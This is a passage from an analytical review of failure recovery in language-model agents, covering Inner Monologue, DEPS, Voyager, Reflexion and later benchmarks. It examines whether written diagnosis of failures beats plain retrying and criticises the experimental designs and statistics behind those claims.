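| Drawers, with interference | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
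| All trials | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Inner Monologue distinguishes in its introduction between retrying after a chance failure and replanning when a step cannot work. Some of the interference required only a retry and some required the robot to choose a different skill, but the results table pools the two. The improvement from 0% to 44.4% on drawers could come entirely from retries, and object feedback added nothing to it. SayCan also has no explicit way to retry a failed skill, so the comparison is between a robot that can retry and one that mostly cannot.

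Object feedback had its largest effect on fetching and carrying with interference, where one would expect substitution to matter. It raised success there from 25% to 75%. But the number of trials is small. SayCan's overall 30.8% matches 12 successes in 39 trials, and the 25% and 75% could each come from four trials. The kitchen prompt also demonstrates substitution in a worked example where the robot goes to fetch water, finds tea, grapefruit soda and chips, and takes the soda.

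In some runs, the planner ignored the feedback and proposed skills involving objects that weren't there. The success check also made mistakes, and a false report of failure led to needless retries.

### The block that was too heavy

The best-known example of replanning in Inner Monologue is not in these tables. The instruction was to put any two blocks in a purple bowl. The model chose a purple block, which the researchers had made too heavy for the robot to lift, and the attempt failed. After receiving the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the model proposed finding a lighter block and completed the task.

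The hint gave the cause of the failure, and the model chose a substitute that met the same need. To do so, it had to infer that any other block would do if the robot could lift it. This is means-end reasoning, but an easy case, because the instruction allowed any two blocks. A harder test would have omitted the hint and checked whether the model attributed the failure to the block's weight, the robot's grip or chance.

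In another case, a person changed the task while the robot was working, then told it to finish the previous task, and the planner switched both times. This resembles the devaluation tests on rats. Huang and colleagues say they obtained such behaviour without similar examples in the prompt, though they found it was not fully consistent under those conditions. But the kitchen prompt for trials with human interaction, which they print in full, includes several examples of people changing their minds. In one, a person turns down an apple and asks for something else, and the robot brings chips.

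### A trained policy on the same tasks

Inner Monologue compares its system in simulation with CLIPort, a policy that acts directly on a camera image and an instruction, without a language model planner. CLIPort learned by imitation from 20,000 demonstrations of four tasks. Both systems were then tested on those four tasks and four new ones, with random errors added to the arm's observations and actions. CLIPort cannot determine when it has finished a task, so it was run both for a fixed 15 steps and with a program that signaled when to stop. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

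| Task | CLIPort, 15 steps | CLIPort, told when to stop | Language model, object list only | Inner Monologue, object and scene feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CLIPort trained on these* | | | | |
| Pick and place | 24% | 74% | 80% | 94% |
| Stack all the blocks | 2% | 32% | 4% | 26% |
| All blocks to one corner or side | 2% | 32% | 30% | 30% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 32% | 94% | 52% | 56% |
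| *New to CLIPort* | | | | |
| All blocks in different corners | 0% | 0% | 20% | 26% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 0% | 0% | 56% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 0% | 0% | 62% | 86% |
| Stack on one corner or side | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% |

When given a signal to stop, CLIPort outperformed Inner Monologue on three of the four tasks CLIPort was trained on, and by a wide margin on filling one bowl. A likely reason is that CLIPort observes the table again before each move. If a block slips, it is still outside the bowl, so the policy picks it up again. This kind of recovery doesn't require language or an explanation of the failure.

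CLIPort never succeeded on the new tasks, even with help. A language model that knew only which objects were on the table succeeded in 56% of runs with the matching bowls and 62% with the mismatched bowls. Scene feedback added about 25 percentage points. Most of the advantage over CLIPort on these two tasks therefore came from understanding a new instruction well enough to write a decent first plan, rather than from replanning.

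### The four parts of DEPS

DEPS adds a written explanation to the loop. Wang and colleagues argue that telling a model only whether a subgoal succeeded is often not enough for it to correct a faulty plan. Their system has a descriptor, an explainer, a planner and a selector, and the controller acts on what these produce. The descriptor, selector and controller work as follows:

$$d_t = f_{\mathrm{DESC}}(s_{t-1}), \qquad g_t \sim f_{\mathrm{S}}(P_t, s_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, g_t)$$

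The descriptor $f_{\mathrm{DESC}}$ turns the game state $s_{t-1}$ into the failure description $d_t$, which the explainer and planner use to write the new plan $P_t$. The selector $f_{\mathrm{S}}$ picks the next subgoal $g_t$ from the plan, and the controller $\pi$ chooses an action $a_t$ that should help reach that subgoal.

In Minecraft, DEPS used two OpenAI models, a GPT-3 model as the explainer and Codex as the planner. The explainer's prompt contains an instruction to explain the failure based on the inventory, followed by three examples. In these, the agent cannot mine iron ore without a stone pickaxe, cannot craft a stone pickaxe because it has no cobblestone or sticks, and cannot craft sticks because it has no planks. All three are true of Minecraft, so they give the model facts about the game as well as a format for its answer. The examples don't include the rule that diamonds need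 an iron pickaxe, so the model must have learned it in training.

Each example includes both an explanation of the failure and what the agent should do next, such as crafting the stone pickaxe first. The explainer therefore does some of the planning, so an experiment that removed it would remove a proposed repair along with the diagnosis.

The selector has little to do with failure. Some subgoals can come in any order, such as getting wood and killing a sheep to make a bed. A trained network $\mu$ predicts how many time steps each subgoal $g$ would take from the current state, and the selector prefers the quicker ones:

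$$\Pr(\text{next subgoal is } g) = \frac{e^{-\mu(g)}}{\sum_{h \in G} e^{-\mu(h)}}$$

where $G$ is the set of subgoals $h$ that the agent could start on now. If a sheep is close by, the agent should deal with it before it wanders off. This saves time, and each task has a time limit.

### DEPS against Inner Monologue in Minecraft

Wang and colleagues tested DEPS on 71 Minecraft tasks that start with an empty inventory, with 30 runs per task. They also wrote Minecraft versions of five other language-model planners. A planner that never revises its initial plan succeeded in 15.4% of runs on average, compared with 21.6% for Inner Monologue, 39.4% for DEPS without its selector, and 48.6% for the full system. For iron tools, the success rates were 0.6% for Inner Monologue, 5.7% for DEPS without the selector, and 13.8% with it.

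The 18-point gap between Inner Monologue and DEPS without the selector may not be due only to explaining failures, because the two systems differ in other ways. Inner Monologue ran on GPT-3, while DEPS planned with Codex. DEPS writes a complete plan as code, with the materials and tool for each step, whereas Inner Monologue chooses one step at a time. Inner Monologue's replanning also already involved some reasoning. Its Minecraft prompt has the model write down what each step requires, and includes an example in which the agent fails to craft a pickaxe and then makes the crafting table it lacked.

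An appendix reports runs of full DEPS with GPT-3 as its planner. DEPS still did much better than Inner Monologue, with 75.4% against 46.9% on basic wooden items and 7.9% against 0.6% on iron tools, so the choice of language model does not explain most of the difference. However, these runs included the selector, which had added nine points to the overall average with Codex.

### Extra rounds compared with chance

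The researchers also varied how many times DEPS could replan. On basic tasks, success rose from 28.6% with no replanning to 79.8% with as many rounds as the prompt could hold. They present this increase as evidence that DEPS improves its plans step by step.

Retrying would also raise the figures. The brackets in the table below show the success rate an agent would achieve if each new plan had the same independent chance of success as the first. I assume a maximum of eight rounds of replanning, or nine plans in total.

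| Tasks | No replanning | 1 round | 5 rounds | Maximum rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wooden items | 28.6% | 50.6% (49.0%) | 80.2% (86.8%) | 79.8% (95.2%) |
| Simple tools | 37.1% | 71.3% (60.4%) | 79.2% (93.8%) | 79.5% (98.5%) |
| Iron tools | 0.5% | 0.5% (1.0%) | 1.9% (2.8%) | 13.8% (4.2%) |
| Other iron items | 0.6% | 2.3% (1.2%) | 2.9% (3.4%) | 12.6% (5.1%) |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

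The bracketed figures are an upper bound for that kind of retrying, because tasks within a group differ in difficulty. On basic items, DEPS stays near or below this bound, so those results are not evidence that the diagnoses helped. It exceeds the bound after one round with simple tools, and clearly exceeds it with iron at the maximum number of rounds.

Fresh attempts at the original odds cannot alone explain the results on the iron tasks. The diagnosis may have helped, or DEPS may have benefited from keeping its inventory when it replans, which starts each new plan closer to the goal than the last. A plain-retry agent that kept its inventory would have the same advantage, but the researchers did not test one. The agent with no replanning may also have run without the selector.

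The diamond row shows even less. The 0.6% comes from a separate set of 671 runs, or about four diamonds. The other entries in the rounds experiment come from 30 runs each, and an agent with a 0.6% success rate would have about an 84% chance of finding no diamonds in 30 runs. Even the 0.6% was below the 2% to 2.5% achieved by the best trained agents of the period.

### What the explanations contributed

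The main Minecraft experiments contain no ablation of the explainer alone. The closest comparison is in an appendix and uses ALFWorld, a text-only game in which an agent finds and handles household objects. Wang and colleagues report that, with the same language model, an agent that replanned without explanations succeeded in 52% of tasks, while DEPS without its selector succeeded in 76%. This is the paper's best evidence that writing an explanation helps. But the weaker agent may also have lacked the descriptor, in which case part of the difference comes from better feedback.

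The ALFWorld prompt shows how an explanation might help. An agent looks for a tomato in the fridge and finds none. The explanation that the tomato is probably somewhere else, most likely on the dining table, gives the agent a new place to search, which the message "failed" alone would not.

In the log of the diamond run, the explainer misdiagnoses the agent's failure to make a furnace. It writes that the agent has no crafting table, although the inventory it was given lists one. The step failed because the plan had not specified using the table. The false explanation still led to a new plan that specified the table, and the step then worked.

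The same log contains a mistake that the model could have caught by reading its own plan. After identifying the need for an iron pickaxe, it plans to smelt one iron ingot but make the pickaxe from three. The mismatch remains in four successive plans while the model repairs other things, and the model corrects it only when the attempt to make the pickaxe fails. The two sticks the pickaxe needs are missing for even longer. In each round, the model fixes only the fault that the game has just reported. An agent that worked backwards from the pickaxe would have counted the ingots at once. This may also be why the iron tasks improved so much after the fifth round, since a long plan can contain more faults than five rounds can expose.

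### Bad plans and clumsy hands

An agent with a perfect plan can still fail if its controller cannot carry it out. DEPS obtained a diamond in 0.6% of runs with its trained controller and in 60% with an oracle controller that carries out subgoals perfectly.

The difference is unsurprising given the controller's success rates. It got wood in 39% of attempts, three pieces of iron ore in 16%, and a diamond in 35% when it had the right pickaxe. Multiplying these by its rates for cobblestone, smelting and making the three pickaxes gives a flawless plan roughly a 1% chance of success if the controller tries each step once.

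The 60% figure is more useful for judging reasoning because it shows that the language model could usually assemble a working plan for a task with about a dozen kinds of step, given feedback on its mistakes. It does not show how often the model would have succeeded by writing new plans without that feedback. The remaining 40% are failures that a better controller would not fix.

Without replanning, GPT-4 succeeded on 49.2% of basic tasks and Codex on 28.6%. DEPS raised GPT-4's success rate to 89.3%. A better language model gets the first plan right more often, so the agent has fewer failures to recover from, and a high final score is weaker evidence that it can recover.

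### How later planners handle failure

Later systems make some of the distinctions that the early experiments blurred. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of networks that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, describes one such network, LoHoVLA. When LoHoVLA detects a failure, it first generates the action again, and it chooses a new subgoal only if the same failure keeps occurring. The review found that such mechanisms are rare and that most of these networks treat a failure as the end of the task.

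*EMERGE-Policy* (2026) includes a verbal diagnosis in a similar sequence. Its language model gives each subgoal a target, an intended change and a criterion for success. When a subgoal fails, the model writes a diagnosis, adds a recovery subgoal and returns to the interrupted plan. If recovery fails repeatedly, for example twice in a row, it revises the whole plan. An experimenter could use a system like this to count local repairs and whole-plan revisions separately, which the Inner Monologue results do not allow.

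In *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025), the language model first judges whether the failed subgoal matters to the task. If it does not, the agent skips it. Otherwise, the system looks for a way to recover. This is closer to means-end reasoning than automatically repairing every failed step, because the decision depends on what the step was for.

Other researchers tried to catch problems before the robot acts. *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agent* (2025) compares a structured description of the current scene with scenes from successful demonstrations, and replans when they don't match. This lets the robot avoid some failures without calling a language model often, but the method depends on having a suitable demonstration.

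Some groups trained models on failures instead of relying on a few examples in a prompt. For *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) altered successful robot runs to produce a large collection of failures, with written reasoning about each, and trained a model to check both plans and their execution. *FailSafe* (2025) pairs each failure with movements a robot can use to recover, because a correct explanation in words doesn't specify how the robot should move. A model trained this way may diagnose failures more accurately, but its recoveries are weaker evidence of reasoning if they resemble those in its training data.

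In Minecraft, *MineEvolve* (2026) stores remedies from earlier failures and retrieves those that suit the current one. If the agent cannot craft a tool because it has no crafting table, the system updates the unfinished plan to include getting one. If the agent keeps moving near a block without gaining anything, the system prompts the planner to clear the way or take another route. Storing remedies saves the agent from diagnosing the same failure twice, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the agent worked out a later repair or looked it up.

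Missing knowledge and bad execution still cause failures. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes a Minecraft agent that always succeeded on simple tasks but never on chained ones such as mining iron ore. Its language model sometimes generated instructions to mine stone with bare hands, the same kind of error that DEPS had to repair. It also generated instructions to gather wood in a desert, where the controller searched for trees until time ran out.

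*StructAgent* (2026) sorts its Minecraft failures by cause. On iron and harder tasks, the most common cause is a controller fault. The agent reaches the last crafting step with a correct plan, then retries that step more than a hundred times until its budget runs out. Changing the plan would not help, because the crafting routine moves the cursor without checking the screen and small errors make its clicks miss. In another failure, the planner stops at a wooden or stone item when the target is iron, because its memory contains no iron examples and supplies the nearest stone one. This happens every time on the affected tasks, so retrying does not help.

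## System demonstrations: revision between attempts in Voyager and Reflexion

Inner Monologue and DEPS change a plan partway through a task, while Voyager and Reflexion make revisions after an attempt ends. Voyager rewrites the program it just ran and tries again from wherever the agent ended up. Reflexion restarts the task in a reset world and carries over only what the model wrote about its earlier attempts. Both systems date from 2023 and ran on models far weaker than current ones, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. Their ablations are still useful because some remove the feedback or the written explanation and leave the rest of the loop in place.

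### One task in Voyager

GPT-4 controls the Voyager agent by writing short JavaScript programs that call ready-made functions for mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. These functions handle the walking and clicking, so Voyager avoids most of the clumsy execution that limited DEPS, and its developers, Wang and colleagues, did not compare it directly with agents that play from the screen image.

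GPT-4 also chooses the tasks. It reads a summary of the agent's inventory, surroundings, past successes and past failures, then proposes something new that should be within reach, such as crafting a stone shovel. Each round of work on the task has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a program. Its prompt contains the task, the agent's state and up to five stored programs that may be relevant. After a failed round, the prompt also contains the old program and the feedback on it, and GPT-4 has to explain why the code didn't complete the task before it writes new code.
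2. The program runs in the game. The functions print messages to the game's chat as they go, and the JavaScript interpreter reports any error.
3. A second instance of GPT-4, the critic, reads the task and the agent's state. It decides whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests how to complete it.
4. After a success, the scaffold stores the program in a skill library and GPT-4 picks a new task. After a failure, the next round begins.

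When the agent tried to make the shovel, the chat messages showed that it could not make sticks because it needed two more planks, and could not make the shovel because it needed two more sticks. GPT-4 then added code that counts the planks and, if there are fewer than two, mines an acacia log and cuts it into planks before making the sticks. GPT-4 had to supply the fact that planks come from logs, which was not in the messages.

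In another case, GPT-4 wrote a program to craft an "acacia axe". The interpreter reported that no item has that name. In Minecraft, an axe made from any kind of wood is called a wooden axe. GPT-4 changed the item to a wooden axe and kept acacia planks as the material. This repair took slightly more inference because the error message did not indicate the correct name.

The critic can give more guidance than either kind of message. In one example in its prompt, an agent assigned to craft a wooden pickaxe has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The sample answer is to craft the pickaxe at the table from three planks and two sticks, which is the whole remaining plan.

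The researchers' code limits how long Voyager persists at an obstacle. It ends a task after four failed rounds, though GPT-4 may propose the same task again later. The world doesn't reset between rounds, and the agent keeps its inventory even if it dies, so a later round can succeed partly because earlier ones gathered some of the materials, as with DEPS.

### Messages that name the missing item

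The researchers built messages such as the one about the seven missing iron ingots into the crafting functions, so ordinary code identifies the missing means before GPT-4 reads the message. GPT-4 still has to work out how to get the ingots, which takes ore, a furnace and fuel.

Much of the rest comes from memory. *Lomekwi* (2026) gives the example of getting rotten flesh, which zombies drop. An agent with no knowledge of the game would have to meet a zombie, find out that zombies drop the flesh, and then kill one. *Lomekwi* points out that GPT-4 had already learned from its training text that zombies drop it, so Voyager never had to discover this. Wang and colleagues could use a Minecraft wiki to answer questions about the game, but found it optional because even GPT-3.5 had learned the rules well enough.

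GPT-4's memory was sometimes wrong. It proposed crafting copper swords, which the game didn't have, and it tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone doesn't burn. These mistakes are more informative than the shovel, because the model had to give up something it expected to work. But Wang and colleagues list them as limitations and don't count how often the loop corrected them.

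*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar lesson from Voyager. Interpreter errors, the state of the game and the success check all bring in information from outside the model that writes the code, so Voyager's success does not show that reflection works without such information. The critic that performs the success check is only a partial outside source. It reads the agent's real inventory, but it is also GPT-4 and can share the code-writing instance's false beliefs about the game.

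### Choosing tasks and noticing failures

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with their own Minecraft adaptations of three other methods that use GPT-4: ReAct, which has the model alternate between written reasoning and actions; Reflexion; and AutoGPT, a popular program that splits a goal into subgoals. The table gives the average number of iterations (rounds of prompting) each method took to make its first tool of each material. Each method had three runs of up to 160 iterations.

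| Method | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | never | never | never | never |
| Reflexion | never | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3 runs) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager without skill library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | never |
| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

Voyager's large advantage over Reflexion in Minecraft probably comes mostly from its automatic choice of tasks, rather than from better recovery from failure. Both agents received the same chat messages, interpreter errors and success checks, and both had four rounds to get each program right. Reflexion lacked Voyager's skill library and automatic choice of tasks, but the library made little difference to progress up to iron tools. Voyager worked through a series of manageable tasks, while Reflexion received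 the single instruction to explore the world and get as many items as possible. In one run, Reflexion collected only a crafting table, planks, a log, dirt and a tulip.

An ablation supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with random selection, Voyager found 93% fewer different items. An agent that tries to make an iron pickaxe before it has any wood will fail even if it interprets its feedback correctly.

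A second experiment gave each agent three runs at each of four set goals: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava and a compass. The agents started in a new world with an empty inventory and had a limit of 50 iterations. GPT-4 split each goal into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT, so the agents' own choice of tasks matters less here. Voyager without its library succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and AutoGPT succeeded in none.

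AutoGPT received the chat messages and the interpreter errors but had no critic. It counted a subgoal as complete whenever the program ran without an error. If a program searched for iron, found none and ended normally, AutoGPT would move on to smelting iron it didn't have. The two systems may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that noticing a failure can matter as much as explaining it.

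In the paper's best-known ablation, removing the critic reduced the number of items Voyager found by 73%, the largest drop for any of its three kinds of feedback. The critic decides when to stop working on a task and suggests repairs, and the ablation removed both functions. Without the critic, Voyager went through four rounds of code for every task, including those it had completed in the first round. It could therefore attempt at most 40 tasks in 160 iterations, whereas the full system found 63 different items. Some of the drop comes from these wasted rounds, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from the loss of the critic's advice.

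The researchers also tested Voyager without the chat messages and, separately, without the interpreter errors. Full Voyager outperformed both reduced versions, and both did better than the version without the critic, though the researchers plot these results without giving figures in the text. In each reduced version, GPT-4 could still read the inventory and the critic's suggestions. It could have worked out the missing planks from the inventory, so the drop in performance without the messages suggests that Voyager relied partly on them to identify what was missing.

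None of these versions tested plain retrying well. Wang and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies, to zero for writing code. Without new information, GPT-4 would tend to write much the same program again, so a retry was unlikely to succeed by chance. They also never removed the instruction to explain why the code had failed, so Voyager's results cannot show whether writing the explanation helped.

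### How Reflexion carries a lesson over

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tested the explanation more directly. Their system has three components and a memory. The actor, $M_a$, is a language model that attempts the task. The evaluator, $M_e$, judges the attempt, and can be a program or another language model. The self-reflection model, $M_{sr}$, then writes a short note about what went wrong. For task $x$ and attempt number $t$, the loop is roughly

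$$\tau_t \sim M_a(\cdot \mid x, \mathit{mem}), \qquad r_t = M_e(\tau_t), \qquad s_t = M_{sr}(\tau_t, r_t, \mathit{mem})$$

where $\tau_t$ is the record of the attempt, $r_t$ the evaluator's score and $s_t$ the note. The scaffold adds $s_t$ to the memory, $\mathit{mem}$, which usually holds the last one to three notes, and the actor reads them at the start of its next attempt.

Shinn and colleagues call Reflexion's method "verbal reinforcement learning", but as in DEPS, the model's weights don't change. The score determines only whether the model writes a note.

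Reflexion is in one respect better evidence than the other early systems. The world resets after each failure, so a later attempt cannot benefit from materials the agent gathered earlier, and any advantage over plain retrying has to come through the agent's notes. But the world is identical after each reset, so a note can help just by recording a fact about it, such as where an object was.

### Household tasks in ALFWorld

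Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 134 tasks in ALFWorld, the text-only household game that the DEPS team also used, such as finding a spatula in a drawer and chilling a tomato in the fridge. The actor was GPT-3 with ReAct prompting. ALFWorld reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has gone wrong, so the researchers wrote a rule to detect failures, which ended an attempt if the agent took the same action and got the same response more than three times, or if it took more than 30 actions. They also tried using a language model to detect failures.

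The rule detects that the agent is stuck but not why, so the diagnosis in the note is the model's own. When Voyager makes a repair after a message about missing ingots, the message already gives the cause.

With the rule, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 tasks over repeated attempts. The baseline used the same rule, but after each failure it reset the world and tried again without a note. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh attempts. Shinn and colleagues put Reflexion's advantage at 22 percentage points, or about 30 tasks.

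Comparing Reflexion with a baseline that also got to retry is better than comparing it with a single attempt. Retrying a mixture of possible and impossible tasks should produce a plateau, as in the example of the agent whose success rate levels off near 50%. The remaining failures were often systematic. In 22% of tasks, the baseline agent ended up acting as if it had picked up an object it didn't have, and further attempts did not fix this. Reflexion eliminated nearly all such failures.

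However, the baseline carried over nothing from one attempt to the next. Reflexion's notes could contain a diagnosis, a list of places already searched or the location of an object, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Shinn and colleagues report that the notes sometimes helped the agent identify an early mistake and change its plan, and sometimes helped it search a room with many drawers and shelves over several attempts. The second use resembles crossing places off a list. Even in the successful desk-lamp transcript they print, the note records which desk the lamp was on.

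### Replaying the last attempt

To test whether reflection helps beyond remembering what happened, an experiment needs a version of the agent that rereads its last attempt without writing a reflection. Shinn and colleagues ran such an experiment on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. They gave the model the relevant passages, so it only had to reason about them. Their released code lets a user choose what the model reads when it retries: nothing about its last attempt, the record of that attempt, its reflection, or both.

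Adding the reflection raised accuracy by 8 percentage points over replaying the last attempt. The replay version already showed the model its previous reasoning and that its answer was wrong, so the main difference was the written lesson. This comparison comes closer to testing diagnosis than the ALFWorld result does, but 8 points is only eight questions. Writing the reflection also takes an extra model call, which the replay version could have used for another attempt.

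Telling the agent that an answer is wrong also gives it information. After each attempt, a program compared the agent's answers with the answer key, and the agent retried only the questions it had missed. Although it never saw the correct answers, it could not replace a right answer with a wrong one. In ordinary use there is no answer key, so the agent would have to decide for itself which answers to revise.

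None of the baseline agents, which simply retried, solved any HotPotQA question on a later attempt that it had missed on the first, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0.7, which should produce some variety. Plain retrying worked better on other tasks. In *DecompGym* (2026), one plain regeneration corrected 67 of 119 failed first attempts, while one retry with reflection corrected 94. The HotPotQA results may exaggerate the advantage of reflection because plain retrying gained so little from chance.

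### Tests that the model writes for itself

In Reflexion's programming experiments, the model writes up to six tests for each problem, runs its program on them and revises the program if any fail. The base figures below come from GPT-4 writing a single program per problem. HumanEval and MBPP are collections of short programming problems, and the HumanEval problems in Rust are the 50 hardest.

| Problems | Base | Reflexion | Share of programs that were wrong although the tests passed | Share that were right although the tests failed |
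|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80% | 91% | 1% | 40% |
| HumanEval, Rust | 60% | 68% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Python | 80% | 77% | 16% | 59% |
| MBPP, Rust | 71% | 75% | 16% | 51% |

Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval was a record at the time and made the method well known. It is weak evidence that the agent diagnoses its own failures, because the base model got one try and Reflexion got several.

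The last two columns show how often the model's tests misjudged its programs. On MBPP in Python, where Reflexion did worse than a single attempt, 16% of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. The agent stopped revising these programs because it had no failure to explain. When the tests failed, the program was correct 59% of the time, so the model was usually looking for an error that the program did not contain. Shinn and colleagues considered these false alarms less harmful, because the model may recognise a bad test and leave the program alone. But this requires the model to reject its feedback, which is harder than following it.

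They then removed parts of the system on the 50 Rust problems:

| Version | Runs tests | Writes a reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | No | No | 30 (60%) |
| Tests only | Yes | No | 30 (60%) |
| Reflection only | No | Yes | 26 (52%) |
| Reflexion | Yes | Yes | 34 (68%) |

The comparison between the tests-only version and full Reflexion is the most direct test of verbal diagnosis in either paper. In both versions, the model learned which tests had failed, received the Rust compiler's unusually detailed error messages, and could revise its program. Revising without first writing an explanation gave no improvement over the base model. Shinn and colleagues observed that the tests and compiler caught errors, but the model's fixes did not reflect this feedback.

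The result fits the idea that a model has to work out why a program failed before it can repair it, but the difference is only four problems out of 50. If the explanation made no difference and the two versions disagreed on only those four problems, all four would favour full Reflexion by chance one time in 16. The evidence would be weaker if any other problems went the opposite way. Reflexion also did not test swapping in explanations of other failures, which could have shown whether the content of the explanation mattered or only the extra computation used to write it.

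In Reflexion's programming experiments, reflection without tests did worse than no reflection. The model had no signal that a program was already correct, so it kept revising until it ran out of attempts. This wasted rounds, as removing Voyager's critic did in Minecraft, and it also lost working programs, because each new program replaced the last.

### A shopping site and a weaker model

Reflexion did not do significantly better than ReAct on WebShop, a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a customer's request. Its reflections were not helpful, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four attempts at each of 100 requests because the agent showed no sign of improving.

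The Reflexion paper attributes the agent's success in ALFWorld and failure in WebShop to the kind of alternative each task requires. In ALFWorld, the agent can see its available actions, so if the tomato isn't in the fridge it can try the table. In WebShop, it often has to invent a different search query, and the site's search engine handles ambiguous wording badly. Some versions of HotPotQA also require searches, but Wikipedia's search handles imprecise queries better. The WebShop failure is evidence only about the 2023 agent, since a more capable model may write better queries.

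Reflexion also didn't help starchat-beta, a small open model, which solved 26% of the Python problems in HumanEval with or without it, averaged over eight runs. Shinn and colleagues conclude that the ability to specify corrections to one's own work emerges in larger models. Poor tests could also explain the result, because a model that solves a quarter of the problems may not write tests good enough to reveal its mistakes.

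The HotPotQA results don't show the benefit of reflection rising steadily with capability either. When the models had the relevant passages, Reflexion raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 60% to 77%, and GPT-4's from 68% to 80%. This cut the older model's mistakes by 43% and GPT-4's by 38%. When the models had to search Wikipedia themselves, the reductions were 36% and 20%. With only 100 questions, these differences may be chance, but they don't support the idea that better models gain more from reflection once they can do it at all.

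### What later agents kept

By 2026 the loop was textbook material. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define a language-model agent as a language model plus a harness (their word for the scaffold). They list a self-reflection harness among the five main ways of interacting with a model.

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) added screenshots to Voyager's loop so that the agent could build things as well as collect them. The original system avoided building tasks because its critic could not see the result. The new agent, which used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4, attempted five structures, including a pole, a wall and a pyramid, ten times each. It completed 18 of the 50 attempts, with 12 successes in 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 in 25 on natural terrain. Its critic wrongly passed two more attempts, both unfinished pyramids.

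Many of the failures on natural terrain happened because the agent didn't move to a level spot where it could finish the structure. Smyth and Suglia found that it did not change its approach even after repeated failures. The obstacle was an uneven surface, and the agent received no message identifying what it needed to overcome it. The design also limits how the agent can respond, because the model receives no feedback until a program finishes running. If the first row of a wall is crooked, the agent builds the rest on top of it.

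Their tests also show how much Voyager depended on its model and prompts. With GPT-4o and minimal changes to the prompts, the agent needed 11 iterations to make a wooden pickaxe and 19 for a stone one, compared with 6 and 11 for the original. Adding screenshots made little difference. Smyth and Suglia suspect that the developers had tuned Voyager's prompts to GPT-4.

*MineEvolve* stores both procedures that worked, as Voyager did, and remedies for failures, which resemble Reflexion's notes. Each remedy must name a trigger and an action that the agent can carry out, and a filter rejects vague advice such as "try again" or "be more careful". With GPT-5.5 as planner, the system succeeded on 40% of hard Minecraft tasks (those involving iron, redstone, diamonds or armour), compared with 12% for DEPS using the same controller. DEPS had managed nearly 10% with Qwen3.5-Flash, a cheaper model, so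 a better planner alone improved its results only slightly. The comparison between the two systems does not separate the effect of the remedies from that of the stored procedures.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied learning from failures separately from learning from successes. They tested three current systems that store lessons in different forms, using ten language models in environments that included ALFWorld and WebShop. For each model, they picked tasks that it had failed three times in a row. The agent then learned only from its failures, without being told that it had failed. This is a harder test than the original Reflexion experiments, in which the agent received an evaluator's verdict.

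The lessons helped the agents complete some of the tasks they came from, but rarely improved performance on new tasks and sometimes reduced it. This was partly because the agents misdiagnosed what had gone wrong. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, misidentified the cause in 25% to 39% of the updates the researchers reviewed, depending on the environment. But when the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, performance on new tasks was still no better than without lessons in four of five cases, because the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps and conditions of the original task.

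Telling the agents whether they had succeeded helped a little, but letting them learn from successful attempts helped considerably more, which fits Voyager's results. Voyager's library held only programs that had passed the critic, and reusing it in a new world cut the average time to reach the set goals from 26–36 iterations to 18–21. Reflexion's notes recorded only failures, and Shinn and colleagues used them only to retry the same task, so their experiments could not show whether the agent had learned a general causal rule or a correction for one particular room.

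## Controlled comparisons of diagnosis with plain retrying

*DecompGym*, a benchmark from October 2026, compares diagnosis with plain retrying in 12 recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model wrote programs for 81 optimisation tasks, such as cutting stock material into the widths customers ordered while using as few pieces as possible. The programs had to use decomposition, which splits a large problem into a master problem and subproblems that pass information back and forth. A program succeeded if it finished within 60 seconds, found a valid solution by this method, and came within 1% of the best possible result. A separate language model read the code and judged whether it followed the method.

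When a program failed, the researchers continued from that failure in two ways. Under regeneration, the model started again in a new session with only the original task. Under reflection, the model read its failed program, the program's output and the judge's reasons, and wrote advice. A new session then used the advice to revise the program. Both approaches stopped at the first success or after ten attempts.

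With 12 models and 81 tasks, there were 972 cases. The first attempt, which both approaches shared, succeeded in 853 of them.

| Attempts allowed | Solved with regeneration | Solved with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 853 | 853 |
| 2 | 920 | 947 |
| 3 | 936 | 963 |
| 10 | 963 | 970 |

The first retry solved 67 of the 119 failures (56%) under regeneration and 94 (79%) under reflection. Over all retries, the success rates were 39% and 66%. The first-retry figures are a better comparison because they cover the same 119 failures for both approaches. Later retries covered only the cases each approach had not yet solved, and 81 of regeneration's 281 retries went to nine cases that it never solved.

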